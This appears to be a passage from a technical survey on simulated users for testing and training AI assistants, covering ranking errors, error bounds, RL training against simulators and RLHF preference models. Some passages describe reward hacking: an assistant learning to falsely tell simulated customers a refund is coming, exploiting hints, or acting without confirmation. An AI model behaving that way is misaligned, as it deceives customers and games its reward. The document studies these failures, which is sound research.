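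### When a wrong score still picks the right agent

A company choosing between two agents needs to know only which is better. If a simulator adds 14 points to every agent's success rate, the company still picks the better agent. That agent will do 14 points worse with real customers than in simulation, but the company has no regret, because the other agent would have done no better. The simulator can rank the agents wrongly if it inflates one agent's success rate more than the other's.

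Suppose agent A does well when customers explain everything at once and badly when they reveal it bit by bit, while agent B copes with both. If 90% of simulated customers explain everything at once, but only 30% of real ones do, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with customers who explain everything at once | 90% | 80% |
| Success with customers who reveal it bit by bit | 50% | 70% |
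| Success with simulated customers | 86% | 79% |
| Success with real customers | 62% | 73% |

The company chooses A, with a shortfall of 24 points and a regret of 11. This is a covariate shift, since only the mix of customers is wrong. Similarly, if one agent understands African American Vernacular English better than its rival, that advantage won't show up in tests with a simulator that writes only Standard American English.

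Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested only one agent with people, so neither study shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. The evidence on rankings comes from other tasks. SimulatorArena (Dou et al., 2025) covered 18 assistants that helped people with mathematics and writing. According to *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), SimulatorArena's best simulators, which had profiles of individual users, reached a rank correlation of about 0.70 with human judgments, so the rankings matched fairly closely but put some assistants out of order.

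*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. Each simulator ranked nine agents, and the researchers compared its ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench), which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. SimulatorArena's simulator did best, with 0.67, or 30 of the 36 pairs in the correct order. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism and ranking together reached 0.44, or 26 pairs. Random ordering would average 18. One language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions as approving or critical, so any errors it makes in reading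 people could affect both rankings.

One of their examples shows how simulated users can miss differences between agents. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted faults in a simulator to test whether existing quality checks would detect them. One fault was an instruction to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. A direct comparison of rankings detected the fault, but none of the three sets of checks they borrowed from earlier work did. Checks on whether simulated users sound realistic may therefore miss the error that matters most when choosing between agents.

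Work on coding agents gives similar results. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from recorded sessions by listing what each person wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. The simulator checks the agent's work against this list before each reply. Its ranking of five models agreed with a ranking from real users on nine of ten pairs, compared with eight for the published ranking from an earlier simulator. The earlier simulator chooses when to send the recorded user's own messages. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that annotators shown a real session and one from this simulator mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But Kim and colleagues found that when a new agent did something the recorded agent had not, this simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on.

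The best model also depended on how users stated their requests. When the opening request was detailed, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third. When it was brief, they swapped places. These groups had only 26 and 32 tasks, and Kim and colleagues ran each model once per task, so chance may explain some of the difference. If the pattern is real, simulated customers who explain everything at the start would favour GPT-6 Sol, even though most real customers don't do this.

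### Rewriting the prompt or training the simulator

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language did not increase. The gap in the agent's success widened from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

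Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results when they adjusted the simulator. Telling it to use polite words sparingly reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyan participants increased it by 8.6. Without the human results, a developer could not have predicted which of these edits would help. Adding demographic facts to personas had similarly mixed effects in the simulated policy experiments.

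Zerhoudi and colleagues compared prompting with training on a multi-turn search assistant. By default, their user simulator, AutoSim, wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. They trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

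| Version of the simulator | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Examples of real messages in the prompt | 0.94 |
| Best of the prompting methods | 0.84 |
| Small model trained on real messages | 0.45 |

One prompting method repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the changes that helped. It shortened the simulated messages to human length, but the classifier could still pick them out. Training a small open model on real messages removed the difference. Further rounds of training on only the messages that the classifier scored as most human left the AUC between 0.42 and 0.50.

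Three human judges each spotted the default simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the trained one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would average 15, so a score as low as 4 suggests that the judge noticed a difference but mistook the simulated user for the real one.

Zerhoudi and colleagues ran searches with queries from real and simulated users and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how well they placed relevant passages near the top. On the harder of two sets of conversations, real users' queries scored 0.02, the default simulator's 0.15 and the trained simulator's 0.03. A developer who released any system scoring above 0.05 would have released this one based on the default simulator, although real users found nothing relevant 86% of the time. Shortening the default simulator's queries removed less than half of the overestimate.

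The ranking of search systems, by contrast, didn't depend on which version wrote the queries. It agreed well with expert assessments because a separate language model that was good at judging relevance did the judging. Realistic messages therefore mattered for deciding whether to release a system but not for choosing the best one. However, among the six systems closest in quality, agreement with the experts' ranking was too weak to distinguish from chance in one of the two years tested. The "real" messages are also a stand-in, since the organisers of a search competition wrote them.

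A simulator trained on real conversations may still fail when paired with an agent unlike the one in its data. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They secretly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and searched poorly. Participants reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it.

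Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary of the results under the same title, describe testing three customer simulators with both the good and the bad assistant. One simulator had only a prompt, which included advice to quit if annoyed, and its replies stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two used human conversations, either as examples or as training data. Although those conversations involved only the good assistant, both simulators showed more frustration with the bad one and rejected more of its suggestions. A developer comparing assistants needs simulators that react this way, because a simulated customer who is equally patient with both makes the assistants look more alike than they are.

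Even so, a classifier identified nearly all the simulated conversations in this study, including those from the trained simulator. It classified whole conversations using features that included how predictable the turn-taking was, which may be harder to imitate than the wording of a search query.

The team behind the User-Sim Index also trained a simulator on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on τ-bench the simulator scored 93.2 for reactions to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for people. It scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1 on the whole index because it did worse on ratings and on reproducing the agent's success rate with people.

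Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Measuring one agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 human conversations. Comparing two agents that succeed 64% and 59% of the time takes about 1,500 conversations with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human tests therefore need the most conversations when agents are close in quality, which is also when a simulator's ranking is least reliable.

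## Assistants trained against simulated users

When developers train an assistant on simulated users, a faulty simulator affects the assistant's behaviour as well as its scores. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant talks with a language model playing the user, and a program or another model scores the finished conversation. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the assistant attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the replies from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse attempts less likely.

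Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the environment in which the assistant learns. The user determines what follows each reply, much as the rules of a board game determine what follows each move. A language model told to play a user gives more predictable answers than people do. As in τ-bench, the simulator is also given the user's goal at the start, while the assistant has to work it out from the messages.

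As before, π is the policy (here the assistant), M is the simulated users and P is the real users. Training searches for the assistant with the highest V(π, M), but its performance with real users is V(π, P).

### How errors build up over a conversation

The simulation lemma limits the difference between these two values. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 for processes that move from state to state. Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is slightly below 1. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε in total variation distance, and its rewards by at most ρ, then for every policy

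|V(π, M) − V(π, P)| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

With exact rewards, an ε of 0.1 and a γ of 0.99, the lemma allows a difference of 990. But no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is useless here. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace another tenth of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They replace the right-hand side with

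1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 91 in the example. No smaller bound covers every case, because Lobel and Parr construct two processes whose values differ by exactly this amount.

The same reasoning gives a simpler formula for a conversation that has a limited number of turns and ends in success or failure. In this setting, a real user and a simulated user talk to the same assistant.

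1. If their probabilities for the next message differ by at most ε, they have at least 1 − ε of their probability in common. One can therefore pair the two users so that they send the same message with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. While the two conversations are identical, the assistant's replies can be identical too. Each further user message therefore multiplies the chance that the conversations still match by at least 1 − ε.
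3. After H user messages, that chance is at least (1 − ε)^H.
4. Matching conversations have the same outcome, so the two success rates differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

If ε is 0.1 and the user sends five messages, the success rates can differ by up to 41 percentage points.

| Difference per message (ε) | 5 messages | 10 messages | 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 points | 10 points | 18 points |
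| 0.05 | 23 points | 40 points | 64 points |
| 0.1 | 41 points | 65 points | 88 points |
| 0.2 | 67 points | 89 points | 99 points |

An assistant can do much worse with real customers than with simulated ones if real customers leave early. Suppose it always solves the problem in five turns, simulated customers never give up, and real ones have a 10% chance of giving up at each turn. The assistant then succeeds with every simulated customer but only 59% of real ones.

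That formula limits the shortfall, but regret can be twice as large, as in Lin and Zrnic's bound for scoring rules, because the simulator can underrate the best assistant as well as overrate the chosen one. In the example, regret can reach 82 points. An assistant that would succeed with every real user might score 59% in simulation, and training could then choose one that scores slightly higher there but succeeds with only about 18% of real users.

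An ε of 0.1 is hard to meet. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the difference in the share of very short messages was enough to put people and GPT-4o at least 0.28 apart. If every turn differed by that much, the formula would allow a gap of 81 points after five messages. But even the most favourable general-purpose simulator in that study raised the agent's success by only about 14 points. The bound treats any difference between messages as one that could decide the outcome, though small differences such as a missing "please" rarely do. It shows how errors can grow with the length of a conversation, but it poorly predicts the gap for any particular product.

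### How training finds the simulator's mistakes

The bound holds for every possible assistant, but training does not pick one at random. Dann, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that a simulator fitted to be accurate on average can fail in the situations optimisation leads the policy into, as the straight line did in the dose example. A simulator can be right 99% of the time but wrong about one crucial step, and a policy can learn to reach that step repeatedly.

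Suppose a simulated customer leaves satisfied whenever the assistant says that a refund is on its way, even if it has not issued one. If human agents rarely said this falsely, the error hardly affects how well the simulator predicts their conversations. But an assistant whose reward depends on satisfied customers will learn to say it to everyone. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) identifies sycophancy, here a simulated user's habit of agreeing with the assistant's mistakes, as a weakness that training can exploit in this way. Unlike the noise behind the optimiser's curse, which shrinks as data accumulate, this problem isn't solved by more simulated conversations, because longer training gives the assistant more chances to find the simulator's mistakes.

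In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. They varied the customer's temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At a temperature of 0.1, the customer was nearly predictable, and the assistant's training reward rose faster and higher than at a temperature of 1. They then tested both assistants on τ²-bench, an extension of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

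On the shop tasks, when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the score of the assistant trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other assistant kept its score and eventually overtook it. The first assistant's score did not fall this way when DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, played the customer, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the decline.

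The reward in this experiment came from comparing the final database with the correct one, so the assistant could not raise it merely by pleasing the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulated customer, though they don't show such conversations. Their best model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. No people took part, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, so the gain may come partly from those phrasings.

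Dann and colleagues propose fitting the simulator to withstand exploitation. They look for the simulator M that minimises

max over π of |V(π, P) − V(π, M)|

which is the largest error it makes about the value of any policy. An opponent searches for the policy that exposes the simulator most, and the developer collects real data where that policy goes and refits. They prove that the opponent's search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They did not try it on conversations, where the data would have to come from real people talking to an assistant designed to expose the simulator.

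### One assistant, several simulators and 283 people

Suh and colleagues tested how the choice of simulator affects the assistant that real people end up with. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the two judge models that scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. The simulators in the main experiment were all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

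The simplest simulator was the language model instructed to play a user with a certain goal. Another version began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third received a random persona, such as an impatient user. For the last simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

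They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better reply, from which the conversation continued. The study compared the untrained assistant with two of the trained ones.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
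|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants detected no improvement from training against the role-playing model. They often called the resulting assistant's writing stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and more engaged in the conversation, though some found its responses too long.

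To compare more simulators, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, held out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and judge models not used in training check it against a list of requirements. The win rate below is how often a trained assistant met more requirements than the untrained one, which met 51.1% of them.

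| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas, newer model with 32 billion parameters | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 61.5% |
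| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Making the role-play more realistic helped, but every fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than any role-playing one. Using a larger, more capable role-playing model brought no statistically significant gain. The largest fine-tuned simulator produced a clearly better assistant than the two smaller ones, perhaps because a bigger model captures more of the variety in real messages.

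WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulators somewhat, because its tasks come from the same collection as the simulators' training data. Their advantage was largest in creative writing, where assistants trained against them met 12.9 percentage points more requirements than those trained against simple role-play. It was not significant in mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing, the kind of task where the choice of simulator matters most.

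### Testing with a different simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired each trained assistant with simulators not used in its training. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations with other assistants. The table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
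|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with simple role-play scored about as well as the best one when its own simulator played the user, but about 10 points lower when either fine-tuned simulator did. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest throughout, even with role-playing users it had not been trained with. Suh and colleagues also compared it with an assistant trained on role-play with real opening messages. Its lead grew over the conversation with fine-tuned users, as expected if errors build up from turn to turn, but stayed about the same with role-playing users.

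Suh and colleagues suggest testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for testing with people. Their results only partly support this. The cross-simulator test correctly ranked the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator above the one trained with simple role-play. But in the same test, training with simple role-play raised the score by about 12 points over no training, and people did not notice that gain. The writing tasks may explain part of this discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the judge models give high scores for things that people don't care about, in which case changing the simulator would leave that part of the problem in place.

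### More varied simulated users

A simulator can also fail because its reactions, even if realistic, vary too little. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call this simulator collapse in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. Language models tend to return to their most typical answer, so an assistant trained against one learns narrow strategies that suit that answer and transfer poorly to other simulators and to people.

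Suppose a broadband company trains an assistant to fix connections. The assistant can tell the customer to restart the router, which works for 95% of customers who know which box the router is and 10% of those who don't. Or it can describe the box first, which takes longer and works for 85% of both groups. If every simulated customer knows which box is the router, training favours the short instruction, with an expected success rate of 95%. If 40% of real customers don't know, the actual rate is 61%. The shortfall from the expected rate is 34 points, and the regret relative to describing the box first is 24 points.

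The simulator can avoid this without getting the 40% right, because describing the box first becomes the better strategy in training once about 12% of simulated customers don't know the router. Variety can therefore remove regret even when the proportions are wrong, as long as the missing type of customer appears often enough.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making simulated users more varied. In Verbalized Sampling, the simulator lists possible replies with their probabilities and a program draws one, which produces less typical reactions. In Co-Training, the assistant trains against a population of simulators that also keep learning, so it cannot learn to exploit just one of them. On three benchmarks, including τ²-bench, Verbalized Sampling raised success with unfamiliar users by up to 9% over training against a single simulator, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. A study with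 real users found a similar gain.

The simulator in *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines variety with realism. The researchers trained it on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also identified 13 common behaviours, such as adding new demands bit by bit or failing to answer a clarifying question, and rewarded the simulator for showing them at plausible moments.

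They then trained one assistant with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested both in eight environments with nine other simulators. The assistant trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. In a further version, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote notes on how each of the assistant's replies could have been better. Training with these notes raised the average to 31.1.

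No people talked to the trained assistants, so tests with the nine simulators are the only evidence that the gains carry over. Five of the nine are general-purpose assistants playing users and probably behave similarly, which makes the test weaker than the number suggests. The private thoughts a model invents may also differ from what a real user would think, and coaching based on them would pass on the mistake. The comparison changes realism, variety and the underlying model at once, so it does not show which of them helped.

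### Training on messages with missing parts

Another approach is to train the assistant under an error it is expected to face. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied users whose information reaches the assistant incomplete. They left the simulated user's opening message whole, split each later message into sentences, and replaced some of those at random with a marker reading "inaudible". The simulated user doesn't know that anything is missing, and the rest of the task stays the same.

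They trained small language models with GRPO on the shop tasks of τ²-bench. The table gives the success rates of the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, when each later sentence has a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being lost.

| Messages in training | Complete in the test | 20% lost | 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 20% lost | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
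| 40% lost | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixture of the three | 51.0% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Loss rising from 0% to 40% | 52.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

An assistant trained on complete messages scored 41.2% when 40% of sentences were missing, a drop of 12.7 points. An assistant trained on messages with the same share of sentences missing did no better, scoring 39.2%. The mixed schedules scored one or two points higher, which is within the noise. The wrong model of the user therefore came with a large shortfall, but training with the right one would not have produced a better assistant. Results were similar on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

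On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues told the assistant that replies might be incomplete. It then asked questions five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success hardly changed. They also took 150 conversations in which a useful detail seemed to have gone missing and continued each from that point in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the score by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% after excluding conversations that a later check found had lost no required booking detail. Asking after every loss recovered only 12%. In a separate probe, the models listed as missing more than half of the details they had already received, which suggests that they were bad at keeping track of the information they had.

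GRPO is badly suited to teaching this because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Suppose an assistant makes three attempts to book a restaurant table, each time knowing the area, the food and the number of people, but not the day. In two attempts it asks for the day and gets the booking. In the third it tries to book without the day, fails and runs out of turns. Under GRPO, the question about the day gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search in the same successful conversation.

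Their alternative, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimisation), compares attempts at points where they were in the same situation. Before each action, the assistant writes a note, hidden from the user, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Turns with matching notes from different attempts form a group, and each turn gains or loses credit according to how well its attempt ended compared with the others in the group. The question about the day then gets more credit than the failed booking. The notes don't have to be accurate, as long as attempts in the same situation produce matching ones.

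On ToolWOZ, with 40% of sentences lost in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5%, and that of a model half its size from 72.0% to 76.8%. On τ²-bench, STAGPO beat GRPO by 3.5 points with the larger model, but beat GRPO with mixed losses by only 1 point. The τ²-bench reward also gave partial credit to failed conversations, so the grouping may not account for all of that gain.

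Most of the benefit seems to come from better credit assignment rather than from training on damaged messages. When Bao and colleagues trained with STAGPO on complete messages and tested with 40% of sentences lost, the two models scored 80.8% and 72.9% on ToolWOZ. Training on damaged messages added less than 1 point for the larger model and about 4 for the smaller. The 4-point gain is weak evidence that such training helps, because two versions of GRPO training for the smaller model, both with 40% of sentences lost, differed by about 10 points (62.1% and 72.0%).

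The experiments also show that an assistant can learn from cooperative simulated users to make changes without waiting for confirmation. When a simulated user's "yes" to a proposed change was lost, the untrained assistant asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on complete messages, it went ahead 78% of the time. Waiting for the answer gained the assistant nothing in training, because the τ²-bench reward checks only the final database and a simulated user who has asked for a change will nearly always confirm it, whereas a real customer may say no.

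All the users in these experiments were simulated and, unlike them, real people don't mark omissions with the word "inaudible". Bao and colleagues list silent omissions as a subject for later work. These omissions would probably be harder to handle, because the assistant would have no sign that anything was missing.

### Choosing among the remedies

Fine-tuning the simulator on real users has the clearest support from human judgements, with people choosing the resulting assistant over the untrained one 58% of the time. This method requires records of real conversations, so the simulator learns how people reacted to the assistants of that time. Suh and colleagues note that the simulator must stay realistic as training changes the assistant, which may start to say things that nobody in the records ever responded to. They suggest retraining the simulator from time to time, or starting from the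 middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. Short simulations help because the conversational bound grows with the number of simulated messages. With an ε of 0.1, the gap is at most 19 points for two messages and 41 for five.

Adding variety takes less work, since it may only require a higher temperature or a different prompt. Yu and colleagues found that it also helped with real users. But random sampling can only bring out reactions that the underlying model sometimes produces. If the model never plays a customer who can't find the router, a higher temperature will only vary the wording of customers who can. Suh and colleagues found that random personas helped, but fine-tuning on real messages helped more. A developer with suitable records should probably start with fine-tuning and then check whether the simulator's reactions are varied enough.

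Training under an expected error suits a developer who can name the error in advance, such as words dropped by a speech recogniser. The results on lost sentences suggest first checking whether the assistant can learn anything from the damaged conversations. If training on them works no better than training on clean ones, improving how the assistant assigns credit to its own turns may be a better use of effort than making the simulated damage more realistic.

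A developer using any of these remedies still needs people to compare the trained assistant with the untrained one, because simple role-play produced gains in judge models' scores that people did not notice. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement requires about 300 independent comparisons if people choose the trained assistant 58% of the time, and about 1,200 if they choose it 54% of the time. Choices by the same person in one conversation are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

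## Chat models trained on the preferences of raters and users

Simulated users are a fairly new source of reward for chat models. The older source is people, who read two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a score and trains the chat model to raise it. The raters serve as the population model, because the developer optimises the assistant for their preferences and then releases it to everyone.

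### From choices to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of replies from many chat models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's reply.

To learn from many such choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a hidden reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

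P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. Training then has two stages.

1. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts it until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. The result is the reward model.
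2. The developer trains the chat model π to maximise its average reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the untrained model π₀. The penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point.

For each prompt, the best policy has a simple form:

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β)

A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys newer methods that skip the separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

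### A majority that cares a little and a minority that cares a lot

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe. Answer A is short, and answer B also lists the allergens. For 70% of raters, A is slightly more convenient and worth 1 unit more than B. The other 30% have an allergy in the family, and for them A is worth 5 units less than B. On average, A is worth 0.8 units less than B, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

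If every rater picks the answer they prefer, 70% pick A. The reward gap that best fits this split is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 in favour of A. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(8.5), which is nearly 4,800. A chat model that gave each answer half the time before training now gives A 99.98% of the time. The average user is 0.4 units worse off than before, and regret is 0.8, the whole difference between the two answers.

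This happens because the model of how people choose is wrong. Bradley-Terry treats a 70/30 split as one mild preference that everybody shares and expresses with some noise. In this crowd every rater is certain, and the split carries no information about how much each side cares. Training still pushes the chat model in the wrong direction if each rater does choose noisily, as Bradley-Terry assumes. In that case 73% of the first group and under 1% of the second pick A, or 51% overall. The fitted gap falls to 0.055, and the trained chat model gives A 63% of the time.

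A second error is to ask the wrong people. The next table changes only the mix of raters.

| Raters who need B | Average value of A over B for them | Fitted reward gap | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | +2.20 | over 99.99% |
| 30% | −0.8 | +0.85 | 99.98% |
| 45% | −1.7 | +0.20 | 88% |
| 55% | −2.3 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 70% | −3.2 | −0.85 | 0.02% |

A is the worse answer on average once more than a sixth of people need B, but the fitted reward favours A until half of them do. If the developer recruited raters through an allergy charity and 70% of them needed B, the chat model would give B almost every time, which happens to be right for a public in which 30% need it. A developer who noticed the skewed sample and reweighted it to match the public, as in a treatment trial, would make the assistant worse. The model would go back to giving A, because the skew had been offsetting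 the error in the fitted reward.

The third error is in the raters' judgements. Suppose the raters with allergies are skimming and don't notice that A leaves out the list. They pick A too, and the vote is unanimous. A better choice model or a better sample wouldn't help, because the raters' answers don't reflect their interests.

### When there are more than two answers

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats fitting a reward model as an election. It reports a proof that, with unlimited data and if the model can give each reply any reward, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival. The rule tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate.

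The fitted reward also depends on which rival replies are in the sample. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, so A scores higher. The developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The first group ranks the replies A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so the fitted reward now puts B above A, even though no rater's preference between them has changed. Language models often produce near-copies. One proposed fix gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others in the sample, but it requires a definition of how similar two replies must be to count as copies.

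Halpern and colleagues describe two further ways that training can disregard the preferences of a minority, or even of everyone. Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which removes the 30% minority's votes from the data. A reward model also has to score every reply with one set of parameters, so in some constructed cases a simple model ranks a reply below another even though every rater prefers it. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with real reward models.

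### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do, such as how they drive or fly. Learning from their choices between two replies is a special case. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a model of the person, commonly Boltzmann rationality, which extends Bradley-Terry to any number of options by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

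Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the reward inferred with it is badly wrong. They prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers continuous actions, such as the position of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. If the possible rewards are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

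The construction adds a tiny departure from the model exactly at the observed data. Suppose a thermostat records that someone set it to 21.3702 degrees. Under the model, people choose temperatures scattered around the one they like, so this person probably likes about 21. But suppose people who like 10 degrees choose exactly 21.3702 once in a thousand times, which hardly changes their overall behaviour. Almost no one else chooses that exact value, so the record is much stronger evidence that the person likes 10 than that they like 21.

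Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, since the quirk has to match the recorded actions. Their second theorem excludes them with a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward's parameters vary, the log-probability of each action must form a hill with one summit, curving downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if making chocolate more valuable has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more valuable still never brings vanilla back. Under this condition,

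average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real person and the model

If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, an error of about 0.2. This limits the error in the reward but not how badly a policy optimised for that reward could do, because some environments amplify small disagreements about what is valuable.

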